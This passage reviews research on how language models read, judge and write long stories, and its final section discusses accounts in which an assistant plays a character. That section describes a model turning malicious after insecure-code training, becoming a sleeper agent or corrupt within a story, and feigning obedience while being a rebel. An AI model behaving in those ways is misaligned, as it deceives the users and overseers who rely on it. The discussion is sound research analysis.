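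Some items have no certain answer. One backstory would make the Sweeper Monk, a character in Louis Cha's *Demi-Gods and Semi-Devils*, about 120 years old during the novel. Other characters over 100 are still healthy and skilled in combat, and the labelers couldn't agree whether 120 was reasonable.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of the models on the full set, with an average F1 of 65.1 across the two labels. Three people who had not labeled the original items judged 100 of them, from books they knew, and scored 81.7. The next table compares people and models on those 100 items. For the last column, the researchers read the explanations and counted an answer only if its reasoning was also valid.

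| | Source of information | Average F1 | Right answer (%) | Right answer, valid reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | The book | 81.7 | 82 | 79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Memory | 64.3 | 68.7 | 43 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Memory | 65.0 | 65.0 | 47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Excerpts | 60.7 | 66.3 | 47 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | The web | 62.5 | 63 | 51 |

With only 100 items, the 13-point gap in right answers between people and Gemini 2.5 Pro is not much larger than chance could produce. The 36-point gap in reasoning is much too large to be due to chance. Gemini reasoned correctly on 43% of the items. A model that understood only that many and guessed on the rest would get about 43 + 57/2 = 71.5% right, which is close to Gemini's actual score.

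One faulty explanation concerned Taishi Ci, a warrior in *Romance of the Three Kingdoms*. In the backstory, he rescues Wu Anguo, a captain at Beihai, who thanks him with a handwritten copy of a famous treatise on strategy. This contradicts the novel because both men are fighters who never show interest in strategy. The model correctly answered "contradict", but because it claimed that Wu Anguo appears only in a battle at Hulao Pass and so had no connection with Beihai. In fact, he fought in that battle as part of Beihai's forces. Scoring only the answers would have missed this mistake, as it would have missed the faulty explanations in NoCha.

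### The models didn't have the novels

PRELUDE's main weakness is that none of these models read the books. In the August 2025 version, models either answered from memory after seeing five worked examples or used 40 search results of 500 tokens each, about 20,000 tokens in total, or 5% of an average book in the set. The people they were compared with had read the books before and could consult them. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how well a model reads a whole book.

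The excerpts raised GPT-4o's F1 on the full set from 57.8 to 62.9 but lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 65.1 to 60.7. They also made most models more likely to reject a backstory. DeepSeek-R1's F1, for example, rose from 53.4 to 66.9 on contradictory backstories and fell from 69.2 to 51.3 on consistent ones. In one backstory for *Demi-Gods and Semi-Devils*, Murong Bo's dying mother urges him to remember his family's feud with the ruling dynasty. This fits the novel, where a flashback reveals that she trained him harshly to restore the family to power. A model given excerpts rejected the backstory because the most prominent excerpt stressed what fathers in the family had taught their sons.

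Yu and colleagues conclude that better general reasoning doesn't necessarily lead to better reasoning over long texts. This goes further than their evidence, since the models received only excerpts, not whole books. They tested GPT-4o with different amounts of excerpted text and found that about 20,000 tokens worked best, but GPT-4o was not the strongest model for this. Gemini 2.5 Pro can take in a million tokens, enough for the whole of a typical book from the set. In SagaScale, it did far better with whole novels than with excerpts, so testing it on whole books here could easily have changed the result.

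A model's accuracy can depend heavily on how the evidence reaches it. *Narrative World Model* (Saifullah, Kornmaier and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that keeps a structured record of a serial as it grows, including who knows which secret and which promises are still open. Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model from 2026, answered 176 questions that needed evidence from at least two chapters, and got 89.8% right with evidence from this record and 17.6% with ordinary excerpts. The gap may be exaggerated, because the researchers work for the company that built the system and had removed every question that the best-matching excerpt could answer. Still, a current model could evidently answer most of these questions once something else had found and organized the evidence.

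PRELUDE has an advantage over older tests because its items are hard to answer from memory. Without any text, GPT-4o answered 56% of a sample of PRELUDE items correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Without the books, it answered 80.2% of NoCha's public sample correctly, which is another reason to discount high scores there.

No later version seems to have filled the gap. The 2026 conference abstract *Benchmarking Narrative Comprehension in Long-Context Large Language Models*, by Li, one of PRELUDE's creators, describes a task in which the model receives the full novel. But the abstract repeats the 2025 results, and none of the methods it lists gives a model the full text. Gemini 2.5 Pro is still the best model named.

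### Plot holes in short stories

If models had trouble with stories only because books are long, they should do well on stories of a few pages. Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, tested this with plot holes, where a story contradicts itself. A well-known example is Dr. Watson's war wound, which is in different parts of his body in different Sherlock Holmes stories. They count a statement as this kind of error if the rest of the story, together with readers' ordinary beliefs about the world, implies that it is false.

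To create plot holes, the researchers had GPT-4o divide a published story into three acts and pick out facts established in the first. A second model rewrote the story as if one of these facts were false. The researchers then joined the original first act to the rewritten second and third, so the later acts contradicted it. At least three people checked each result, and about 70% passed. The final set had 207 stories with a plot hole and 207 unaltered ones, averaging 731 words. A second set of 200 fairy tales averaged 2,703 words.

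Models had to decide whether a story contained a plot hole. For the stricter location score, they also had to identify at least one sentence on each side of the contradiction. A program that always answers "no plot hole" gets about 50% on both measures.

| | Short stories, yes or no (%) | Short stories, location (%) | Longer stories, yes or no (%) | Longer stories, location (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
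| GPT-4o, reasoning step by step | 64 | 58 | 56 | 42 |
| o1, medium effort | 70 | 65 | 61 | 53 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76 | 67 | 56 | 35 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 73 | 66 | 54 | 37 |
| People | 76 | 68 | not measured | not measured |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did as well as the nine English students who judged 50 of the short stories. But on the longer stories, which still fill only a few pages, it was close to guessing. With 200 stories, a score must be above about 57% to be clearly better than chance. Only two models scored higher than that: o1 and a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that verified its findings in a second step, which scored 60%. GPT-4o without step-by-step reasoning was right at the threshold, with 57%.

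The number of possible comparisons helps explain why a few extra pages would matter so much. A NoCha claim specifies what to check, but a plot hole could involve any two sentences. A story of n sentences has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 1,225 for 50 sentences and 19,900 for 200. More reasoning did not reliably help. When o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, went from low to high effort, it wrote over five times as much before answering, but its location score on the short stories fell from 52% to 47%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet improved with reasoning, from 55% to 66%.

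The drop may not be entirely due to length. The longer set contains only fairy tales, while the shorter one also has myths, legends and historical fiction, and nobody measured how much worse people do on the longer stories. People tended to miss details, whereas models reported contradictions that weren't there. For example, models treated a character's bluff as an inconsistency, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged a character who says he won't try any suit more than once and then tries on several.

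All these models date from early 2025 or before, and results for newer leading models are hard to find. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) reused the test late that year to train models but still quoted the original scores.

### Characters who act out of character

de Langis, Öncel and colleagues (2025), in *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian*, used even shorter stories and told the models exactly what to judge. They took 18 pairs of stories from psychological experiments and added seven of their own. The two versions in a pair differ only in one passage near the beginning. In one version, for example, Mary is a vegetarian, and when she later orders a cheeseburger, the story stops making sense. The same order is unremarkable in the other version. Experiments on people with this kind of story suggest that readers notice the conflict immediately, even when the sentence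 follows smoothly from the one before.

Six open-weight models rated each story's coherence from 1 to 7. Llama 3.1 70B separated the coherent and incoherent versions best, with average ratings of 6.47 and 4.61. Qwen 2.5 7B gave them 6.63 and 6.61. Four of the six models rated the two versions less than one point apart, and asking for a true-or-false answer didn't help.

However, all of the models did assign a lower probability to the sentence about the cheeseburger when Mary was a vegetarian. The researchers also trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activity at the end of that sentence, and it told the versions apart with about 80% accuracy. By the end of the story, its accuracy was much lower, and close to chance for the smaller models.

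A model chooses words according to their probability when it writes, so it may avoid an inconsistent sentence that it would fail to criticize if asked. Tests of judgment could therefore underestimate how well a model keeps to a story when it writes.

The models also reacted more strongly to events that don't suit a setting, such as wearing old jeans to a formal restaurant, than to characters who violate their own traits. People showed no such difference. General knowledge is enough to recognize the wrong clothes for a restaurant, but a reader can learn only from the story that Mary is a vegetarian. The models' trouble with speculative fiction in NoCha has a similar explanation. But the test used only 10 stories about settings and 15 about traits, and the models were small or medium-sized, so the result is only tentative evidence about current systems.

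### Contradictions in stories that models write

Ahuja and colleagues also ran their best plot-hole detector, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the verification step, on model-written texts. It reported plot holes in 31% of a set of fairy tales. Of the models that summarized those tales, GPT-4o had the lowest rate, at 45%. For another set of tales, the detector reported plot holes in 14% of the originals, 27% of Claude 3.5 Haiku's modern retellings and 53% of GPT-4o mini's. Many of these reports are probably false alarms, so only the increases over the originals are very informative.

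Some of the new plot holes came from omissions. In one tale, a dragon falls asleep for a year, his brothers wake him, and he chases a prince. Claude 3.5 Haiku's summary left out the brothers, so the dragon chased the prince while supposedly still asleep. This omission made the plot contradict itself, whereas the omissions that proofreaders marked in *BooookScore* made summaries confusing.

A summary has an original to follow. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Stories*, studied stories that models mostly had to make up, using 2,000 prompts that asked for 8,000 to 10,000 words. o4-mini, a small OpenAI model, searched each story for pairs of contradictory passages and quoted both. In one story, a hospital file gives a patient's name as Michael Johnson, but his identification card says Robert Wilson. In another, a lady in Victorian London takes out her iPhone. To compare stories of different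 lengths, the researchers calculated

error density = contradictions / (words / 10,000)

for each story and averaged the results.

| Model | Average length in words | Contradictions per story | Average error density |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 9,050 | 0.09 | 0.113 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5,584 | 0.16 | 0.305 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8,929 | 0.37 | 0.520 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 3,724 | 0.15 | 0.541 |
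| GPT-4o | 1,241 | 0.09 | 0.711 |
| MiniMax-M1 | 1,442 | 0.38 | 3.447 |

Li and colleagues conclude that most models still struggle with consistency. The best models, though, seem to make few contradictions. The checker found about one for every 11 stories by GPT-5, each roughly a tenth as long as a novel.

The checker found only 55% of 1,000 contradictions planted in 200 stories. If it missed the same share here, the true figures would still be only about 0.16 contradictions per story for GPT-5 and 0.67 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two professional writers found just 17% of the planted contradictions, but they were paid a dollar per story and read all 200 in two days, so their result isn't a good measure of what a careful reader would notice.

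The number of contradictions grew roughly in proportion to a story's length. If every new statement were equally likely to conflict with each earlier one, contradictions would grow faster, with the square of the length, and the later of the two conflicting statements would come, on average, two-thirds of the way through the story. For the seven kinds of contradiction whose positions Li and colleagues report, the average position was between 12% and 49% of the way through. Either the models were not losing track of the story faster as it went on, or the checker was worse at noticing late contradictions. *ConWriter* (2026), which presents a system for writing long stories, suggests that length usually increases the risk of errors, but some of the models in that study had a lower error density in stories four times as long.

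The contradictory passages were often far apart. For errors about places and dates, the average distance was about 30% of the story, or 2,700 words in a 9,000-word story. For slips in point of view, it was under 5%. The most common errors concerned facts and details such as names and numbers, followed by errors in the timeline and plot logic. A low error density therefore shows that a model kept details consistent, but not that the story developed toward a fitting ending, because an aimless story can still be free of contradictions.

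These studies don't show that models have the same weaknesses in writing as in reading. The models that wrote best in *Lost in Stories* are newer than any in the plot-hole study. Writing is also easier in one respect, because a model can leave out details it would later have to remember. Only GPT-4o was tested in both studies. It did poorly at finding plot holes in stories of about 2,700 words, but the stories it wrote were all under 3,000 words, even though the prompts asked for at least 8,000.

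## Experiments on length, retrieval and training

A model may misjudge a claim about a novel because it has too much text to process, because it fails to find the evidence, or because it finds the evidence and draws the wrong conclusion. Comparing different books can't separate these causes, but several experiments come closer to separating them by changing one factor and keeping the others nearly fixed.

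### The same questions with less text

Karpinska and colleagues did this with four short-story collections in NoCha. Models judged the same pairs of claims twice, once with the whole collection (about 129,000 tokens) and once with only the relevant story. The stories averaged about 8,500 tokens. (The paper also gives a figure of about 21,000, which is probably the length of the longest.)

Claude 3 Opus lost up to 44.5 points of pair accuracy when it received the whole collection. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o had smaller but still substantial losses, and the two Gemini models lost little. The 44.5-point drop apparently comes from a single collection, and NoCha has only about 15 pairs per book, so the exact size means little. The Gemini models also refused to process two of the four collections, so their stability can be judged on only the other two.

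The claims and the evidence were the same both times, so there is good reason to think that the extra text caused errors in some 2024 models. The result doesn't show how, because a model with the whole collection has to find the right story as well as process more text. Length wasn't the only problem, since all the models did fairly poorly even with a single story.

*Too Long, Didn't Model* (Hamilton, Hicke and colleagues, 2026) investigates the length at which models begin to fail. The paper came out in March, but its seven models date from early 2025. The models read 40 out-of-copyright novels, ten in each of four length groups. They summarized each novel in one sentence per chapter, gave the last known location of every character, and estimated how much time passes in the story.

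Human answers for 40 novels would have cost too much, so Hamilton and colleagues compared each model with itself. Each model first did the tasks one chapter at a time, and the researchers combined the results. They scored how closely the model's answer for the whole novel matched its combined chapter answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the table, lengths are in thousands of tokens, and the last column gives the average score for randomly paired answers.

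| Task and model | Under 32 | 32–64 | 64–128 | Over 128 | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary, GPT-4.1 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.27 |
| Summary, DeepSeek V3 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Summary, Gemma 3 27B | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.16 | – | 0.25 |
| Locations, GPT-4.1 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Locations, Qwen 3 32B | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.04 | – | 0.00 |
| Time, GPT-4.1 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
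| Time, Llama 4 Scout | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.24 |

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that none of the models kept a stable understanding beyond 64,000 tokens. This fits the location task, where the average for the seven models fell from 0.16 for novels of 32,000 to 64,000 tokens to 0.08 for the next length group. But the conclusion seems too strong for summaries. GPT-4.1's summaries matched its chapter summaries as well for the longest novels as for shorter ones, and those of Llama 4 Scout and Gemini 2.0 Flash got only slightly worse. Gemma 3's score of 0.16 is below the score for random pairs, so the model may have stopped producing usable summaries, which is a different problem from misunderstanding the story.

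The time estimates are of little use here. On average, the models did as well on novels of 64,000 to 128,000 tokens as on the shortest ones, but they did equally well when given only the title and author.

Even the location scores need some care, because they were low for short novels too. Part of the score is the overlap between two lists of characters:

overlap = (characters in both lists) / (characters in either list)

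If a model names 40 characters when it reads chapter by chapter, and only the 10 most important when it reads the whole novel, the overlap is at most 0.25, even if it places all 10 correctly. Long novels usually have more minor characters, so some of the decline could come from the model leaving them out. Comparing a model with itself also penalizes it for reinterpreting an early chapter after reading a later one, as a good reader sometimes does.

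Another experiment in the same study varied how much of each novel the model was given. The researchers asked about only the first quarter, half or three quarters of a novel's chapters, and in some runs they removed everything after that point. Removing the later chapters improved the answers, most of all for long novels and short portions. As with the story collections, the model did worse when it was given text it didn't need, but here a model given the full text also had to work out where the portion ended.

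The Fiction.liveBench test varies length by shortening stories from Fiction.live, a website where writers share and discuss their work. According to Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, it has 36 questions about 30 stories. Models answer questions about each story at several lengths, from nearly the shortest text that keeps the key details up to the original. The questions are about what characters know or believe, the order of events, and things the text only implies, so they come closer to testing whether a model understands the plot than a needle test does.

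With 36 questions, each is worth almost three percentage points, and a score of 75% has a 95% interval of roughly 59% to 86%. Small differences between models could therefore be due to chance. Comparing one model's scores at different lengths is more reliable, since the questions stay the same. However, whoever shortened a story already picked out the key details, which is part of the task for a reader of the full story. A drop in score from the short version to the long one therefore combines the effects of length and of having to pick out what matters.

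### Length when the evidence is easy to find

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025; not the SagaScale group) tried to remove the difficulty of finding the relevant facts. They used short tasks in arithmetic, school math, general knowledge and programming. The facts were together at the very beginning of the input, where models usually find things most easily, and the question came last, after up to 30,000 tokens of filler.

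In a separate run, the researchers asked the models to recite the facts and the question word for word. With unrelated essays as filler, Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, recited the facts perfectly for 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems. But its accuracy at solving the same problems was about 24 points lower with the filler than without it.

The essays could have distracted the model, so the researchers replaced them with blank spaces, and accuracy still fell. In one example, the prompt states that x1 is 100, that x2 equals x1, and that x3 is x2 + 46. Without added spaces, the model answers 146. With 25,000 spaces before the question, it writes that x2 equals 100, but a few lines later it writes that it can't work out x3 because it doesn't have the value of x2.

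Finally, they masked the filler so that the model could use only the facts and the question. This version differed from the short one only in the distance between the facts and the question. The table shows accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, another small open-weight model.

| Task | Llama, no gap (%) | Llama, 30,000-token gap (%) | Mistral, no gap (%) | Mistral, 30,000-token gap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
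| Adding three listed numbers | 97.0 | 47.0 | 66.0 | 32.0 |
| School math | 86.1 | 66.5 | 64.5 | 49.4 |
| General knowledge | 62.8 | 41.7 | 53.8 | 42.0 |
| Programming | 57.3 | 7.3 | 34.8 | 26.9 |

This is probably the clearest demonstration that length alone can hurt performance, even when nothing distracts the model and it can easily find the evidence. Du, Tian and colleagues connect the result with earlier work that attributes such problems to a bias, learned in training, about where in a text things appear. A model that has rarely had to use facts from so far back may be worse at using them, even though it can copy them out.

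It is unclear how much this matters for leading models. The masking experiment included only the two small models, and the researchers did not check whether larger ones could recite the facts. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, less than a quarter of the length of a typical novel, GPT-4o lost seven points on school math, one on general knowledge and none on addition. Gemini 2.0 gained six points on school math. An Anthropic model did much worse, losing 67.6 points on general knowledge. Its score of 14.6% was well below the 25% it would get by guessing among four options, so it was probably failing to give proper answers. The figures for this model may also contain an error, because two of its four rows in the paper are identical.

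*LongBench Pro* (2026), a test on long texts in two languages, reports that the amount of text more recent models can use effectively is still often less than their developers claim. The gap was smaller for stronger models.

If length alone hurts performance, shortening the text should help even when the model can already find everything in it. Du, Tian and colleagues tested this by having a model copy out the relevant facts and then solve the problem in a new prompt that contained only those facts. When the original prompt included 26,250 tokens of essays, this method raised Mistral's accuracy on school math from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o gained up to about four points on questions that require finding an answer among many documents.

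This remedy probably works better for local facts than for claims about a whole story. To confirm Emily Sparrow's pregnancy, a model only needs to copy out one sentence. To identify the father, it has to copy out John's confession to Annie, which it can recognize as relevant only if it has already connected Annie with Emily.

### More steps and more text

*NOVELHOPQA* (Gupta, Lu and colleagues, 2025) varied the number of reasoning steps and the length of the text independently. The researchers had GPT-4o write questions about 83 out-of-copyright novels, with 1,000 questions for each number of steps from one to four. They first chose a paragraph containing a keyword that appears at least 50 times in the novel, such as a character's name, and GPT-4o wrote a question about it. For each further step, they added another paragraph containing the same keyword and a related keyword, and GPT-4o rewrote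 the question to draw on all the paragraphs.

The paragraphs needed to answer a question total about 190 tokens for one-step questions and 920 for four-step questions. Models answered first from these paragraphs alone, then from continuous stretches of the novel that included them. The table gives the average accuracy of seven models from 2024 and 2025.

| Text provided | One step (%) | Two steps (%) | Three steps (%) | Four steps (%) |
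|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the relevant paragraphs | 94.2 | 93.8 | 93.5 | 93.2 |
| 64,000 tokens | 86.4 | 79.5 | 77.1 | 73.8 |
| 96,000 tokens | 83.5 | 76.5 | 74.7 | 71.9 |
| 128,000 tokens | 81.7 | 73.5 | 72.0 | 68.9 |

When the models were given only the relevant paragraphs, three extra reasoning steps lowered their scores by one point. In 64,000 tokens of text, the same steps lowered scores by almost 13 points. The models could evidently do the reasoning and could usually find a single paragraph, but they had more trouble when they needed several paragraphs from a long text. The best models showed the same pattern. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 96.2% on four-step questions with only the relevant paragraphs, 82.5% with 64,000 tokens and 78.6% with 128,000.

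One simple explanation is that each additional paragraph is another chance to miss something. Suppose a model finds each paragraph with probability q, independently of the others, and must find all of them. Its accuracy on questions with h steps would then be

accuracy = (accuracy with only the relevant paragraphs) × qʰ

At 64,000 tokens, the one-step result implies that q is about 0.92. This predicts 78.8% for two steps, close to the actual 79.5%, but only 65.8% for four steps, where the models scored 73.8%. At 128,000 tokens, the prediction for four steps is 52.8%, but the models scored 68.9%. The models therefore did better than they would have if every step were a separate search. Finding one paragraph may help a model find the next, since they share a keyword, or the models may not have needed every paragraph.

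There is some reason to suspect the second. One of the published four-step examples mentions a swollen river, silent frogs, sputtering lanterns and spinning compasses, and then asks which four omens of a flood the villagers cited. The answer is those same four things. Human checkers judged that about 95% of the questions they saw needed the intended number of steps, but a question like this one gives away what to look for at every step. Linking paragraphs through a shared keyword is also much simpler than following a plot. The results are better evidence of how well models collect scattered facts than of how well they work out what those facts mean together.

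The way Gupta and colleagues filtered the questions is also puzzling. They say they removed any question that any model missed when given only the relevant paragraphs. This would ensure that the remaining questions were answerable and that later mistakes came from the longer text. But they removed only 37 to 42 questions at each level, while the weakest model alone missed 9.1% of the one-step questions, or about 91. At least 54 of the questions it missed must have stayed in the test, so the actual rule was apparently less strict. This weakens the comparison a little, but it can't explain the main result, because the models scored 19 points lower on four-step questions at 64,000 tokens than with the paragraphs alone.

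Memorization doesn't explain the scores, since no model answered more than 7% of a sample of questions without any text. Models scored far lower with retrieval than with 128,000 tokens of text. When they received the seven 350-token excerpts that best matched the question, their accuracy averaged 54.7% on one-step questions and 43.8% on four-step questions. As in SagaScale and NoCha, retrieval left out more evidence than the models missed in the full text.

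The two models that usually did best with long text, o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are reasoning models. *LongBench Pro* reports something similar for long texts in general. Thinking before answering helped substantially, but mainly in models trained to reason. Ordinary models gained little, or got worse, when told to think first. At every length, o1 still scored about ten points lower with four steps than with one.

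### Training on claims about books

If models fail because they have had too little practice with claims about books, training should help. Pham and colleagues developed CLIPPER, a method for producing practice material cheaply. They first had Claude 3.5 Sonnet read whole books and write true and false claims about them, but only 26.9% of a sample of these claims were free of errors. They then had Claude outline each chapter, which reduced books averaging 90,000 tokens to outlines of about 8,700, and write claims from the outlines. Of these claims, 83.3% were free of errors. Claude was evidently much better at writing claims about a whole book after first condensing it.

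Pham and colleagues trained three small models on 8,000 pairs of such claims, with the full books and an explanation of each answer. They tested the models on 1,000 pairs about 53 books that were not in the training set, and on NoCha. Both columns of the table show pair accuracy. ProLong is an earlier Llama model adapted for long texts.

| Model | Own test (%) | NoCha (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 27.9 | 16.5 |
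| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on books | 76.0 | 32.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, original | 51.0 | 24.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, trained on books | 73.9 | 32.4 |
| ProLong 8B, standard version | 34.5 | 16.9 |
| ProLong 8B, trained on very short stories | 63.0 | 24.1 |
| ProLong 8B, trained on books | 75.0 | 32.3 |

The rise from 28% to 76% on unseen books shows that a model of this size can check claims against 90,000 tokens of text. But most of the improvement seems to come from learning how to judge a claim, for example by checking each part of it before answering. The very short stories averaged 742 tokens, so training on them can't have taught ProLong much about long texts, yet it produced a gain of 28.5 points, compared with 40.5 from training on books. A little practice may also be enough to stop a model from giving both claims in a pair the same label, as Command R often did on NoCha.

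Much less of the improvement carried over to NoCha. Training roughly doubled Llama's score, but only from below chance to somewhat above it. CLIPPER's own test used books that weren't in the training data, but Claude had written the test claims from outlines, just as it had written the training claims. The models may also have learned how Claude's false claims tend to differ from its true ones, which wouldn't help with claims that people wrote. The models didn't become much better readers in general either. On NarrativeQA, Llama's score rose from 47.7% to 49.0%, and on another set of questions about novels it fell from 47.8% to 46.5%.

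Half of the training claims drew on a single chapter and half on at least two. Pham and colleagues trained ProLong on each half separately to see how the number of chapters affected learning. The model trained on single-chapter claims did slightly better on both kinds of test claim. Pham and colleagues suggest that small models can't handle the more complex reasoning that multi-chapter claims require.

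It's also possible that the multi-chapter claims don't require much more reasoning. One of them states that Costigan rescues Clio twice, first from Roger on his planetoid and later from a city of the Nevians. The false version replaces the Nevian city with a Triplanetary one. A model can check the two rescues as separate local facts, without relating one to the other. Practice with local facts would then be enough, and a model could score 76% on this test without inferring anything the book leaves unstated.

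### Search guided by a summary

Ordinary search compares a question with each passage of a book separately. *Mindscape-Aware Retrieval Augmented Generation for Improved Long Context Understanding*, first released in December 2025, describes a system that uses a summary of the whole book to guide the search. GPT-4o summarizes each part of the book and then combines the summaries into one. The search program receives this combined summary with the question, and the model that answers can receive it too.

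The researchers tested each use of the summary separately with Qwen 2.5 72B, an open-weight model. The first column below averages its results on five sets of questions or claims, mostly about novels, with three, five and ten excerpts. The second is pair accuracy with ten excerpts on NoCha's public sample. (The row without excerpts has only one result for each test.)

| What the model received | Average of five tests | NoCha sample (%) |
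|---|---|---|
| Only the summary | 55.6 | 31.7 |
| Excerpts from ordinary search | 59.5 | 41.3 |
| The same excerpts and the summary | 64.7 | 44.4 |
| Excerpts from search guided by the summary | 66.4 | 49.2 |
| Guided excerpts and the summary | 67.9 | 52.4 |

The summary helped the search program find better passages and helped the model make sense of passages from ordinary search. The second effect fits the results from FABLES, where isolated quotations also worked poorly. The summary alone did worst on average, so the improvement doesn't come simply from finding the answers in it. A model apparently needs both the outline of the story and the details.

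The NoCha column is much less certain than the averages. Its percentages correspond to a sample of 63 pairs, so the difference between 41.3% and 52.4% is only seven pairs. The sample also covers classic novels that models may already know.

Results for a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 14B, show that better evidence isn't always enough. With ten excerpts from ordinary search and the summary, it got 27.0% of the NoCha pairs right, about the same as guessing. The researchers then trained it on questions from NarrativeQA and on the CLIPPER claims, in each case with a summary and excerpts. After this training, it got 50.8% right with the same NoCha excerpts and summary. These must already have contained the evidence for many of the pairs, but the model couldn't use it before training. Better evidence made more of a difference for the 72B model, which had no such training.

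The improvement in search carries over to unfamiliar books. The researchers trained the search program only on books from NarrativeQA, then tested it on detective novels in Chinese. Its top ten passages included 72.5% of the relevant ones, compared with 66.5% for a program with the same training but no summary, and 55.6% for the untrained original.

All of this depends on having a decent summary first. GPT-4o had already read every part of the book and selected what was important, so the smaller models started with much of the story worked out. The storyline trees of Ou and Lapata and the structured record in *Narrative World Model* gave models similar help. But when Qwen 2.5 7B wrote the summaries instead of GPT-4o, the share of relevant passages that the search found in NarrativeQA's books fell only from 88.1% to 86.2%. A rough plot outline, which even a small model can produce piece by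 piece, seems to be enough for the search to find the right part of the book.

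## What story-arc accounts of long conversations assume

The tests so far measure how well models read, judge or write stories, while story-arc accounts are about how a model behaves in a conversation. These accounts start from how developers build assistants. A model first learns to predict the next token in a wide range of documents, including novels. Developers then train it on dialogues between a user and an assistant, but it still writes each reply one token at a time, as a continuation of the text so far. If the model learned from stories what tends to come next, a long conversation might develop the way stories do.

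Many people who describe assistants in terms of stories claim only that the model plays a character, and far fewer claim that a plot affects what the character does.

### Playing a character and following a plot

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) set out the claim about character in *The Persona Selection Model*. In their view, a model learns to simulate many characters during its first stage of training, later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, and users then deal mainly with that character. They don't present the idea as new, and they cite earlier discussions, including Shanahan and colleagues (2023). They also cite nostalgebraist's *the void* (2025) on how little developers originally specified about the character.

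Most of the evidence in *The Persona Selection Model* is about what the Assistant character is like. For example, training a model to write insecure code can lead it to express a desire to harm people. Marks and colleagues explain that someone who slips security holes into code is probably malicious, so the training makes the Assistant more like a malicious person. The effect disappears if the training prompts ask for insecure code, because writing it is then just following instructions. This is good evidence that models connect behavior with character, but it doesn't show that the character develops over a conversation, since an assistant could play the same character throughout.

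Marks and colleagues separately discuss the open possibility that a model might simulate a whole story in which the Assistant appears, and that the plot could take a bad turn. In a story like the television series *Breaking Bad*, the Assistant would be helpful at first and later become corrupt. In one like *The Manchurian Candidate*, it would be a sleeper agent without knowing it. The Assistant wouldn't plan either outcome, so studying its goals and personality wouldn't reveal what was coming. Marks and colleagues call this "narrative agency" but don't claim that current models have it.

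They do describe one experiment that narrative agency might explain. In one version, a user tells Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it will get a harmless probability problem if a coin lands heads and a request for help poisoning a city's water if it lands tails. The message stops just before the result, and the model continues it. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions with different tasks, it consistently favored the result that led to the task it preferred. Before its assistant training, the same model usually picked that result close to 50% of the time.

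One explanation is that the model has learned to predict situations that turn out the way the Assistant would like. But the model itself may have acquired the Assistant's preferences, or the Assistant's traits may leak into other text the model writes. Even the first explanation, the narrative one, involves only a general tendency for things to go well in a prompt of a few sentences. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether a long conversation follows a plot.

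*The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* (Nardo, 2023) makes a much stronger claim about plot. In its main example, Alice tells Bob that he hates croissants, and Bob agrees that they are terrible. If this exchange appeared on the first page of a novel, a reader might expect Bob to secretly love croissants and eventually lead a revolt against a breakfast tyranny, or to be a sincere croissant-hater in a romantic comedy. According to Nardo, a model gives weight to both possibilities and adjusts those weights as the text continues. An assistant trained to obey a rule could therefore turn out to be a rebel who was only pretending.

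Nardo gives three reasons why training a model to have one trait might make the opposite trait easier to bring out:

- Rules tend to appear in texts where somebody breaks them. This applies to more than fiction, since a forum rule against discussing pink elephants suggests that people there do discuss them.
- Once a text has described a character in detail, describing the character's opposite takes little extra information.
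- Stories usually have an antagonist who reverses the hero's traits, as Cruella De Vil does in *101 Dalmatians*.

Only the last of these reasons depends on plots. *Waluigi Effect*, a reference entry on LessWrong, the online forum that hosts Nardo's post, also includes the "Evil All Along" plot, in which a seemingly good character was bad from the start, among its proposed causes. Anyone who accepts only the reasons about rules and opposites can expect assistants to misbehave without expecting conversations to follow a story.

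### Does the rebel always win?

Nardo also conjectured that a long enough conversation would always end with the model playing the rebel. A rebel can pretend to be obedient, so an obedient line never rules the rebel out, but one openly rebellious line permanently rules out the obedient character.

Readers objected that obedient lines still count as evidence. One of them imagined an obedient character who always writes A and a rebel who writes A or B with equal probability. If both are equally likely at the start, the probability that the character is a rebel after n lines of A is

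P(rebel) = 1 / (2ⁿ + 1)

After ten lines, this is 1/1025. A perfect predictor would write a B at some point in only half of all conversations, no matter how long they lasted.

Other readers defended the conjecture by noting that models have limited memory. If a model's memory holds only the last ten lines, its probability for the rebel never falls below 1/1025, nor its chance of writing B on the next line below 1/2050. B will therefore appear eventually, but it could take thousands of lines. In a conversation of 80 lines, the limited memory raises the chance of a B only from 50% to about 52%. Today's models can also take in far more than 80 turns at once. Nardo conceded in the discussion that the change isn't inevitable, because a model can get stuck in other ways, such as repeating the same word forever.

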